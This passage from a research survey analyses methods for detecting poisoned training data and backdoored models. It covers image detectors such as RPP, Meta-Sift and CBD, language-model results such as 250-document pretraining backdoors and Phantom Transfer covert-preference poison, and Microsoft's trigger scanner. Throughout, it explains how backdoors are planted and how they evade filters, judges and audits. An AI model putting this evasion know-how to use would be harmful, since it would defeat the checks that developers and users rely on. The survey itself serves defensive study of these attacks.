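|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPP | Stability under noise | 94.9% | 9.1% | 89.0%, Adap-Blend |
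| IBD-PSC | Stability when the model's parameters are scaled | 91.3% | 9.9% | 69.0%, Sleeper Agent |
| TED | Changes from layer to layer | 90.9% | 9.9% | 80.6%, Trojan |
| BBCaL | Response to random perturbations | 89.0% | 12.4% | 72.7%, Adap-Blend |
| MSPC | Stability under optimised scaling | 85.6% | 19.0% | 66.7%, Trojan |
| Confusion training | Labels that survive random relabelling | 83.3% | 10.0% | 22.1%, Narcissus |
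| ASSET | Loss after opposed training | 81.5% | 14.4% | 52.9%, Sleeper Agent |
| SCALE-UP | Stability under pixel scaling | 79.3% | 21.2% | 45.1%, Sleeper Agent |
| RE | Reconstructed triggers | 73.7% | 10.1% | 14.3%, Narcissus |
| Activation clustering | Groups in features | 65.6% | 11.3% | 9.3%, Narcissus |
| Spectral signatures | Outliers in features | 65.4% | 8.3% | 12.1%, Narcissus |
| ABL | Low early loss | 60.6% | 5.1% | 1.8%, Narcissus |
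| STRIP | Stability under blending | 57.1% | 16.6% | 0.0%, Narcissus |

RPP's consistency is more impressive than its average. It caught at least 89% of the poison from every attack, while six of the other detectors caught less than a quarter of the Narcissus poison. TED did better against BadNets, catching 100% of the poison and flagging 2.9% of the clean images, while RPP caught 98.5% and flagged 5.9%. The detectors also operated at different false positive rates, and RPP's designers ran the comparison, so its four-point lead over TED and IBD-PSC is weak evidence that RPP is better.

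RPP works only if the classifier has learned the backdoor. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with BadNets, it caught 88.1% of the poison after 20 rounds of training and 98.5% after 100. On MNIST, it missed 27% of the poison when the trigger worked 52.3% of the time. Lin and colleagues argue that nobody needs a defence against an attack that succeeds less than half the time. That may be reasonable for protecting one model, but someone who buys the dataset might train a different model that learns the backdoor better.

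Lin and colleagues also tested RPP against two attacks designed to evade it. On balanced CIFAR-10, RPP caught 99.7% of the poison from one and 90.0% from the other, with false positive rates of 15.9% and 6.8%. Class imbalance made both attacks harder to detect. Lin and colleagues don't claim that these attacks represent every possible informed attacker.

### What a 5% false positive rate costs

Suppose a set of 50,000 images contains 150 poisoned ones, enough to plant a BadNets backdoor. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% flags about 142 of them, along with about 2,492 of the 49,850 clean images. Only 5.4% of the flagged images are poisoned, and the detector misses the other eight poisoned images.

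At its average measured rate of 9.1%, RPP would flag about 4,500 clean images. An owner with plenty of data might accept deleting them all. People could review them instead, but in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies wrongly flagged 9.1% of clean images. At that rate, they would confirm about 230 of the 2,492 false alarms as poison.

The number of flags is almost no help in telling whether the dataset contains poison. A 5% false positive rate produces 2,500 flags on a clean set and about 2,635 on the poisoned one. With 100 reference images, RPP's actual false positive rate varies enough to change the count by typically 1,170 images, far more than the difference of 135.

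A stricter threshold needs a larger reference set. The strictest threshold the conformal method can set is the lowest score among the n reference images, which gives an average false positive rate of 1/(n + 1). With 100 reference images, that means about 500 false alarms in 50,000 clean images. Reducing the average to five would require 9,999 reference images, and the lower threshold would probably miss more poison.

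### The problem of finding clean reference images

STRIP, ASSET, confusion training and RPP all start with images that the checker already believes are clean. A checker with no trusted source has to find those images in the suspect dataset, and a reliable way to do that would solve much of the problem of detecting poisoned examples.

Zeng and colleagues measured how poison in the reference set affected five defences. The largest effect was on the detector that lost almost all its ability when one image in 100 was poisoned. Of the other four, MNTD detects backdoored models, I-BAU and Neural Cleanse remove backdoors, and MW-Net trains a model despite false labels.

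| Defence | Poisoned reference images | Measure | Clean reference set | Poisoned reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 18.8% | 62.7% |
| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Model accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

Only the I-BAU test used less than 1% poison, although the paper's summary attributes the damage to that little poison. The tests of the image detector and MNTD used exactly 1%, and the other two used 3% and 20%.

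RPP may be less fragile, because its threshold depends only on the order of the reference scores. With 100 reference images, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. If every poisoned image scores lower than every clean one, the reference set can contain up to five poisoned images and RPP will still flag all the poison. With 20 poisoned reference images, the threshold would be a poisoned image's score, and RPP would catch only about 29% of similar poison. By the same reasoning, a random sample of the suspect data might serve as the reference set if poison is as rare as 0.3%, but the checker would have to know in advance that it is rare. Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter the reference set and did not test a poisoned one.

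### How Meta-Sift selects a clean subset

Zeng and colleagues proposed Meta-Sift to supply the missing reference set. It doesn't try to find every clean image, only a few hundred or a few thousand that are very likely to be clean. The idea is that a model trained only on clean data should make large errors on poisoned data. Meta-Sift therefore looks for a part B of the dataset D such that a model trained on B has the highest possible loss on the rest:

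maximise Σ_{i not in B} L(θ(B), z_i), where θ(B) minimises Σ_{j in B} L(θ, z_j)

Here z_i is an image with its label, L is the loss and θ(B) is the model trained on B. B must contain the same number of images from each class and at least half the dataset, on the assumption that most images are clean.

Trying every possible B would take far too long, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights during training:

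1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset for one pass.
2. On a second pass, train a small network to set each image's weight from its loss. The network learns to give low weights to images that a model trained on the others predicts badly.
3. Repeat the process to obtain several pairs of classifier and weighting network. The CIFAR-10 experiments used five.
4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur the images, and have each pair weight its own altered version of the dataset.
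5. Average the weights and keep the highest-weighted images in each class.

On CIFAR-10, the method took about 500 seconds. Zeng and colleagues used it to select 1,000 images under each of twelve attacks, and no selection contained any poison in three runs. This is a strong result, but less so than the total of 1,000 suggests, because in eight of the attacks only one class contained poison, so only the 100 images selected from that class tested the method. Poison made up 10% to 33% of that class, so a random selection of 100 would have included about 10 to 33 poisoned images.

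The selected images also worked as a reference set. I-BAU reduced the success rate of a BadNets attack on traffic signs to 10.7% using Meta-Sift's selection, compared with 12.6% using images known to be clean and 96.6% using images chosen at random from the poisoned set.

Meta-Sift becomes less reliable as it selects more data. On traffic signs, it could select about 4,000 clean images when the attacker had changed labels, but against the Narcissus attack its selection stayed highly pure only up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the set. It therefore cannot certify the rest of the data.

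Zeng and colleagues then gave an attacker full knowledge of Meta-Sift and the training data. The attacker could raise the weights of poisoned images, but none reached the top 1,000. The same team designed both the method and the attacks, and left open whether a better attack exists. Poisoning most of a class also breaks the method's basic assumption, and a supplier who controls the whole dataset could do that.

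Meta-Sift's images might work less well for RPP than for I-BAU. A conformal threshold requires reference images that resemble the clean data as a whole, but Meta-Sift tends to select images that keep high weights after cropping, rotating and blurring. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the selected images are unusually consistent. If the model's predictions on them are also unusually stable under noise, RPP's threshold will be too low and it will miss more poison than it should.

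### CBD, a certified detector of backdoored models

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) offers a guarantee about a trained model instead of its training examples. Without using the training set, its Certified Backdoor Detector checks a model with a small set of clean images and raises an alarm if it finds signs of a backdoor.

CBD picks one correctly classified image from each of the K classes, adds noise to it many times and records the share of noisy copies that the model puts in each class. It averages these lists of shares over the K images. The largest number in the average is the model's local dominant probability, or LDP:

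s = ‖(1/K) Σ_k p(x_k)‖_∞

In this formula, p(x_k) is the list of shares for the image from class k. Suppose there are four classes. If every noisy copy stays in its own class, each class averages 0.25 and the LDP is 0.25. If a backdoor pulls 40% of the noisy copies from each of the other three classes into the attacker's class, that class averages (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/4, or 0.55. A small, robust trigger has this effect because the noisy versions of an ordinary image overlap with those of its triggered version.

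CBD again sets its threshold by conformal prediction, but the reference scores come from models. It also depends on clean reference data, because Xiang and colleagues train up to 100 "shadow" models on the small clean set and compare the suspect model's LDP with theirs. In some tests they discard the highest-scoring shadow models, up to 20% of the total, because models trained on little data can have high LDPs without a backdoor.

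Its guarantee applies if

Δ < σ [Φ⁻¹(1 − s*) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)]

Δ is the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the K images, and s* is the LDP threshold. The trigger's robustness is π if the model assigns at least a share π of the noisy copies of each triggered image to the attacker's class. When σ = 1, s* = 0.5 and π = 0.95, CBD is guaranteed to detect any backdoor with Δ below 1.64.

CBD's condition sets a maximum trigger size, while RPP's sets a minimum. Both proofs use the overlap between noisy images to put a lower limit on a score. If that limit is above the threshold, it proves detection for CBD, which raises an alarm when its score is high. A lower limit cannot prove detection for RPP, because RPP detects an attack only when its score is low.

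Xiang and colleagues tested CBD on 50 models per dataset, each with a different random trigger of size 0.75 or less. The table gives their best results across several settings.

| Dataset | Backdoors with guaranteed detection | Backdoors detected | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
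| Tiny ImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% |

CBD detected every backdoor that met the theorem's condition, as guaranteed. The guarantee covered far fewer BadNets backdoors, whose triggers are larger. On CIFAR-10, CBD detected 75% of BadNets backdoors, though the guarantee covered only 25%. At that setting, CBD also falsely flagged 25% of clean models.

CBD could neither detect nor certify WaNet. Xiang and colleagues found that adding noise to the inputs quickly reduced WaNet's success on traffic signs and house numbers. Like CBD, RPP relies on triggers surviving noise, yet Lin and colleagues report that it caught 93.7% of WaNet poison on CIFAR-10. The two papers used different datasets and noise strengths, and neither resolves the discrepancy.

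The two detectors would support different certificates. An alarm from CBD suggests that a model has a backdoor, but it doesn't identify the poisoned examples or show that the backdoor came from the training data. A dataset's buyer could train a model on it and run CBD on the model, but even without an alarm, poison in the dataset might still take effect in a model with a different design. CBD's guarantee has the same practical limit as RPP's formula, because checking whether it applies requires the trigger.

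## Checks on language-model training data

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers pretrain it on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with suitable responses. Neither stage needs a fixed list of classes. Without one, an auditor cannot check class counts, compare an example with its class average, or use a feature audit to look for a smaller group within a class.

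Poisoned text can also be harder to recognise than poisoned images. A stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign is visibly wrong, but a set of instructions and responses can give a model a hidden preference even if every response is correct and none mentions the subject of that preference.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

Earlier studies of pretraining poison assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, even 0.1% would be an unrealistic amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model.

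The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

The planted behaviour was narrow. The model was supposed to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a piece of text is:

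PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t ln p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability of the t-th token given the text before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect stayed about the same despite this more than twentyfold drop, so it depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

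Two further experiments gave the same result. In one, the researchers resumed pretraining an existing model, Pythia, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

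The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues note that a more complex one might need more. They did not test whether a pretraining backdoor survives the safety training that developers normally add. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether pretraining backdoors survive when developers turn models into agents that can browse the web and run commands. It reports that attack success rose with model size in every configuration it tested.

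If an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, they become harder to find as the training set grows. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on roughly 155 million documents. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 155,000 clean documents along with at most 250 poisoned ones. Documents full of gibberish may be easy to filter out by other means, but Souly and colleagues leave data filtering to future work.

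### Checks that work without classes

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran eleven data-level checks on poison that contains no suspicious sentences. They paired the instructions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 examples, with short responses written by another language model. The responses covertly favoured Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. One example in the pro-UK set correctly converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

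The researchers fine-tuned four student models on this data: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. They then asked each student about 50 questions, such as which country is its favourite. They measured attack success as the share of answers that named the target.

One of the eleven checks is a control that deletes a random 10% of the examples. Two others each have a basic version, for an owner who knows nothing about the attack, and an oracle version, for an owner who knows its method and target.

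The word-frequency check compares how common each word w is in the suspect set and in a reference set:

r(w) = f_S(w) / (f_R(w) + 1/N)

f_S(w) and f_R(w) are the word's share of all words in the suspect and reference sets, and N is the size of the reference set. The term 1/N prevents division by zero. Suppose both sets contain a million words, and a word appears 60 times in the suspect set and twice in the reference set. Its ratio is then 60/(2 + 1), or 20. The check deletes every example containing a word whose ratio is above a threshold, which Draganov and colleagues set to flag at most 5% of a separate clean dataset. The basic version uses the original Alpaca responses as its reference. The oracle version uses a clean copy of the suspect set, so the poison is the only difference between the two.

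A language model can also judge the training data. In the basic version, GPT-5.1-mini receives up to 1,000 examples, lists suspicious themes and then checks every example against the list. The oracle version replaces the list with a full description of the attack.

Paraphrasing flags nothing. GPT-5.1-mini rewrites every response, which should destroy any signal that depends on the exact wording.

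For the feature audits, Draganov and colleagues used a sentence encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. They ran activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE on these numbers. They also tried isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and treats examples that end up alone after only a few splits as outliers.

Finally, they trained a classifier on labelled examples of clean responses and of all four kinds of poison, which no real owner would have.

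### How much of the poison the checks found

Draganov and colleagues first tested the word-frequency check and the judge on other poisoned datasets. One contained an odd trigger word, and two came from earlier research on harmless-looking data that changes a model's behaviour more broadly, such as facts about Hitler that lead a model to adopt his persona. The table gives true positive rate / false positive rate.

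| Dataset and version of the check | Word frequency | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Odd trigger word, basic | 100% / 0.0% | 100% / 6.0% |
| Hitler persona, oracle | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.07% |
| Israeli dishes, oracle | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Clean short responses, basic | – / 3.6% | – / 7.8% |
| Phantom Transfer, basic | 4.1–5.1% / – | 0.1–1.2% / – |
| Phantom Transfer, oracle | 4.3–5.4% / – | 1.4–5.8% / – |

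Unless the paper states otherwise, every example in the Phantom Transfer sets was poisoned, so those rows have no false positive rate. The row for clean short responses has to serve as the comparison.

The word-frequency check flagged hardly more of the poisoned data than of the clean data, and many of its flags were for harmless features such as code formatting. The basic judge flagged a smaller share of the poisoned examples than of the clean ones. It drew up a new list of themes for each dataset, so it did not apply the same rule to both, but the rates show no sign that it detected the poisoning.

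The oracle judge's rates are low partly because the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to discard examples that it rated as favouring the target. The test therefore represents an informed attacker, and it doesn't show that a judge would miss poison from an attacker who had not filtered examples this way.

### Attack success after the checks

The next table shows how often the students named the target after training on each version of the data. Each figure is an average over the 16 combinations of student and target, with responses written by Gemma-3-12B.

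| Training data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Clean responses | 0.25% |
| Poisoned, no check | 50.7% |
| Random deletion of 10% | 55.7% |
| Word frequency, basic | 51.6% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 52.8% |
| Judge, basic | 53.3% |
| Judge, oracle | 47.7% |
| Paraphrasing | 35.9% |

The figure for no check is calculated from the individual runs. The paper gives 51% as the average of all 32 undefended runs, but those runs average 44%. The 16 runs on responses from Gemma-3-12B, which are the right comparison here, do average 51%.

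The rise of five points after random deletion is probably chance variation between training runs. Paraphrasing made a larger difference but still left about 70% of the original effect. The other differences are about five points or smaller.

Draganov and colleagues tested the remaining checks on GPT-4.1 Mini alone.

| Target | No check | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest | Oracle classifier |
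|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 34% |
| Reagan | 76% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| Stalin | 65% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% | 0% |
| UK | 46% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 36% |

The paper gives the classifier's accuracy as roughly 30% in one place and 40% in another, compared with 20% for guessing among its five categories. The classifier recognised the Stalin poison best, and that was the only attack it stopped. Filtering left between 4,266 and 11,965 examples for each target, so the smaller amount of training data might also have weakened the attacks.

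The feature audits failed predictably, because a fully poisoned set has no clean majority for the poison to differ from. The Phantom Transfer results are therefore little evidence of how well the same audits would find a small share of poison in mostly clean text.

Deleting examples from a fully poisoned set also cannot lower the share of poison, because every remaining example is poisoned. A backdoor version of the attack is a fairer test because half of its 50,000 examples were clean. It made the students favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan, and this behaviour persisted despite both the oracle judge and paraphrasing.

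### When the share of poison matters more than the count

Draganov and colleagues found that the success of Phantom Transfer depended on the percentage of training examples that were poisoned. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, since both were 40% poisoned. For backdoors, Souly and colleagues had found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples instead.

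The type of behaviour might explain the difference. Clean text rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove a backdoor. Ordinary responses may do more to counteract a general preference, because they affect how the model answers all kinds of questions. Neither study tested this explanation.

The result about count also has broader support than the result about share, which comes from one target, one student model and two dataset sizes. The result about count covered several behaviours and held when clean data increased more than twentyfold in pretraining and a hundredfold in fine-tuning.

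An owner who fears a backdoor needs a limit on the number of poisoned documents, while an owner who fears a planted preference may need a limit on their share of the training set. Draganov and colleagues point out that adding clean data can weaken a Phantom Transfer attack, but the owner must have enough data that they already trust.

Phantom Transfer does not work for every target. In a separate test with 30 public figures, training raised mentions of the target by more than 10 percentage points for only 10 of them, even in the largest student. For seven, mentions stayed the same or fell.

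### Microsoft's scanner for backdoored models

A trained model can provide evidence that is hard to find in its training data. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors without using the training set. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signals:

- Attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences others, changes when a trigger is present. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes more predictable.
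- Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and can reproduce them, including the trigger.
- Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain how the scanner uses these signals:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collect its output under 510 different sampling settings.
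2. Find strings that recur in the output.
3. Put each candidate string x in front of several ordinary prompts p and average the loss γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p) over the prompts.
4. Take the ten candidates with the lowest loss and test whether any of them sharply changes the model's responses.

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. H is mainly the entropy of the output, which falls as the output becomes more predictable. D is a scaled log-probability of the model's normal response, which falls when the candidate makes that response less likely. The weights γ, δ and ζ determine how much each term counts, and a low total suggests a trigger.

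In tests, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence after a trigger, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, so a scanner with a 20% false-positive rate would still flag none of them about one time in 18.

The scanner also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when a prompt contained a certain phrase. In one of the five, it found a string that did not resemble the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The search for candidate strings needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but the final decision requires a suitable measure of harm, which in this test was the presence of known security weaknesses in the code.

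The scanner missed backdoored models when it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or did not rank it among the top ten candidates. Microsoft warns that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and recommends using it as one defence among several. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed trigger phrases, that an attacker could train a backdoor that near matches do not activate, and that the method has no formal guarantee. They planted the backdoors through fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to backdoors planted through a few hundred documents in a pretraining set.

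When the trigger is a topic, the scanner's first step may find much less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 outputs sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and its text would not have activated it. The experiment used short outputs and a single sampling setting, and it tested only whether the model would leak its trigger, not the whole scanner.

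In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct backdoor triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They already knew what the backdoor would make the model do. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

If a scan recovers a trigger, the owner can search the training set for it and might find the poisoned examples. A score for the whole model cannot show which examples are poisoned.

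### Locating a poisoned task

Some poison has no trigger phrase because an entire task activates it. For example, a model might insert the name of a particular animal whenever someone asks for a short poem. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for such behaviour by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model.

The first stage finds the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. At each position in a response, the auditor obtains the probabilities that the two models assign to the next token, P and Q, and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

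JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

KL(P ‖ M) is the sum over all tokens of P ln(P/M). The divergence is zero if the models make identical predictions and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they never give probability to the same token. For each task, the auditor averages the divergence over positions and prompts, then selects the three tasks with the highest averages. The experiments used 141 candidate tasks.

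Harmless fine-tuning also changes predictions, so in the second stage the auditor examines what the models write. The auditor samples responses to the selected tasks and searches for strings of up to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the base model's, ignoring words repeated from the prompt. If one such string appears in at least 60% of the responses to a task, the auditor classifies the model as poisoned. For example, a name that appears in 70 of 100 poems from the fine-tuned model and in none from the base model would meet this threshold.

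Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama and half on Qwen. Each had trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They report that detection closely followed attack strength, with few false positives on clean models.

That relationship is partly built into the method. Sun and colleagues chose the 60% threshold because they count an attack as successful at that rate, so the method would not report a string that appears in half the responses. The method also assumes that the poisoned task is on the auditor's list. Because it relies on differences between the two models, it could miss poison that was already in the base model and affected both in the same way.

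### Questioning the trained model

Draganov and colleagues also audited their poisoned students with three tests. In the first, they used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions another. In the second, they asked direct questions, such as where the student's loyalty lies. In the third, they supplied the start of an answer and let the student complete it. GPT-5 checked the answers from the last two tests for signs that something was wrong.

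Direct questioning raised suspicion in every evaluation of students with the ordinary pro-Reagan poison, compared with 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned Gemma-3. It identified the cause much less often. GPT-5's explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of the evaluations of GPT-4.1, 30% of those of Gemma-3 and none of those of the other two students. The only control was a Gemma-3 model, so part of the difference for the other students could come from the type of model rather than the poison.

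Petri barely separated poisoned student models from clean ones. With its standard instructions, it rated the poisoned models between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, and the control 6.4.

The audits did worse on the backdoored students, which favoured Catholicism only when Reagan came up. Direct questioning raised suspicion in 80% of the evaluations of Gemma-3, 20% for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 0% for OLMo-2. The rate for the control was 10%. None of these evaluations identified a backdoor, and none mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never ask a question that reveals the behaviour.

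### What a negative model test implies about the data

The strength of a negative result depends on how often the test detects the suspected kind of backdoor. Microsoft's scanner missed 12.2% of backdoors with a fixed output. If an auditor initially estimates a 10% chance that a model contains this kind of backdoor, and the scanner never flags clean models, a negative scan lowers the estimate to 0.1 × 0.122 / (0.1 × 0.122 + 0.9), or about 1.3%. The auditor cannot make this calculation for a backdoor activated by a topic, because they have no comparable detection rate.

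That 1.3% is the chance that the model has a backdoor, not the chance that its training data contains poison. Souly and colleagues found no working backdoor in models trained with 100 poisoned documents, so even a perfect test of those models would have missed the poison in their data. If a later owner combined that data with another source containing 150 similar documents, the total would reach the 250 that produced a backdoor.

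A different model may also learn more from the same data. Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Gemma-3 on the same 10,000 examples favouring Neil Armstrong. Mentions of him did not increase in the 4-billion-parameter model, but they rose by 20 percentage points in the 12-billion-parameter model and by 54 in the 27-billion-parameter model. An owner who tested the data only on the smallest model would have seen no increase and might have approved it for the largest.

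## When poisoning can be detected in principle

Every check described so far misses some attack, and published proofs appear to conflict on whether better checks could catch them all. Esfandiari and colleagues prove that effective poisoning always leaves a detectable trace, while cryptographers have designed backdoors that no feasible test can find. The proofs rest on different assumptions about what the attacker controls and what the defender has.

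### Comparing a suspect dataset with a clean one

The theorem of Esfandiari and colleagues concerns a source that was clean at some earlier point, which gives the defender clean data to compare with the suspect data. It assumes that the clean data is exchangeable. Examples Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if, for every reordering σ,

(Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) has the same probability distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₙ)

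Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order of the same cards is equally likely. They are not independent, since dealing one ace makes another less likely. Photographs collected over ten years might not be exchangeable, because the later ones come from better cameras.

The theorem puts no limit on the attacker's computing power, but it assumes that the attacker only changes existing examples, by altering their images, their labels or both. It therefore does not cover attacks that add examples, such as the one in which Souly and colleagues inserted 250 documents into pretraining text.

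The Conformal Separability Test examines one input at a time:

1. Train one model on the clean data and another on the suspect data.
2. For each possible label, score how badly the input with that label fits each dataset. Esfandiari and colleagues use a score based on the entropy of the model's output.
3. Convert each score to a p-value, the share of examples that fit as badly or worse.
4. For each label, take the smaller of its two p-values.
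5. Find the largest of these smaller values, and flag the input if it is at or below a threshold ε.

Suppose the input is a stop sign with a yellow sticker, and ε is 0.05.

| Label | p-value, clean data | p-value, suspect data | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Speed limit | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Warning | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The largest value in the last column is 0.03, so the test flags the sign. No label is plausible under both datasets.

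If both datasets are clean and the input comes from the same source, the correct label is implausible under each dataset with probability at most ε. Adding the two probabilities shows that the test flags at most a fraction 2ε of clean inputs, or 10% when ε is 5%. Esfandiari and colleagues give a slightly lower limit of 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75%. Their proof assumes that two sequences are independent, but they cannot be, because both end with the same randomly drawn example. The error matters little because the two limits are nearly equal.

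The proof that the test catches poison depends on how the paper defines an effective attack. An attack is effective at level r on a given input if it meets two conditions:

- On the clean data, the attacker's label has a p-value below r and below that of the correct label.
- On the poisoned data, the attacker's label has a p-value above r, and every other label is at r or below.

If an attack is effective, the attacker's label is the only plausible one at threshold r under the poisoned data but is implausible under the clean data, so the test must flag the input. The theorem covers every effective attack because it defines effectiveness by the p-values that the test measures. An attack that doesn't meet this definition could still change the model's answer.

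### The test's error rates

Esfandiari and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, with a 7 × 7 pixel patch as the trigger. They scored 500 triggered and 500 clean images that neither model had seen in training. The table gives the results for ε = 0.05.

| Dataset | Poison rate | Attack success | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
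| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 99.6% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 100.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The poison rates were low, but the researchers poisoned a new random selection of images in each round of training. Over 100 or 200 rounds, the model saw many more poisoned images than a fixed dataset with the same rate would contain.

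Detection improved as the attack grew stronger, which fits the theorem. The two meanings of success differ for GTSRB at 0.01%, where the trigger worked on 87.8% of images but the test flagged only 72.5%, so about one in six successful uses of the trigger went unnoticed.

The test also worked on the attack from *Witches' Brew*, which makes a model misclassify one unaltered image. Esfandiari and colleagues trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models, and the attack succeeded in 35% of them. With ε at 0.15, the test missed 9% of the poisoned images and flagged 3% of the clean ones.

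These error rates are good, but the defender in the experiments had the original dataset, from before the poisoning, as the clean reference. Anyone with both versions can find every altered image by comparing the files, without statistics or errors. The test would be more useful with a separate clean sample from the same source, but the experiments did not include this case.

The researchers also supplied inputs that set off the attack. If a dataset's owner tests the models only on ordinary pictures, the two models will agree and the owner will detect nothing. The owner could score the suspect training images instead, since poisoned ones often contain the trigger. This would not work against label-only poison or *Witches' Brew*, because the training set need not include any input that sets off the attack.

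### When a backdoor looks like an ordinary feature

Without a clean version of the data, the defender has to detect poison using only the suspect dataset. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this is impossible in general, because a trigger is just another feature of the data.

In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these pictures tended to label other animals and objects as cats when the researchers added a hat to them. A photograph of a cat in a hat is plausible and its label is correct, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag it.

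Some triggers arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and an earlier study found that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models. If an honest photographer and an attacker produced identical files, any check that uses only the files would have to give the same result for both.

This is an argument from examples, and it does not show that every backdoor is well hidden. It does rule out a check that reads nothing but the data and is right about every possible attack. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that all existing defences depend on assumptions, and they identify cases where each assumption fails:

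- Feature audits need poisoned and clean images to form separate groups, which an informed attacker can prevent.
- Methods that reconstruct triggers often assume that the trigger is small. A hat is not.
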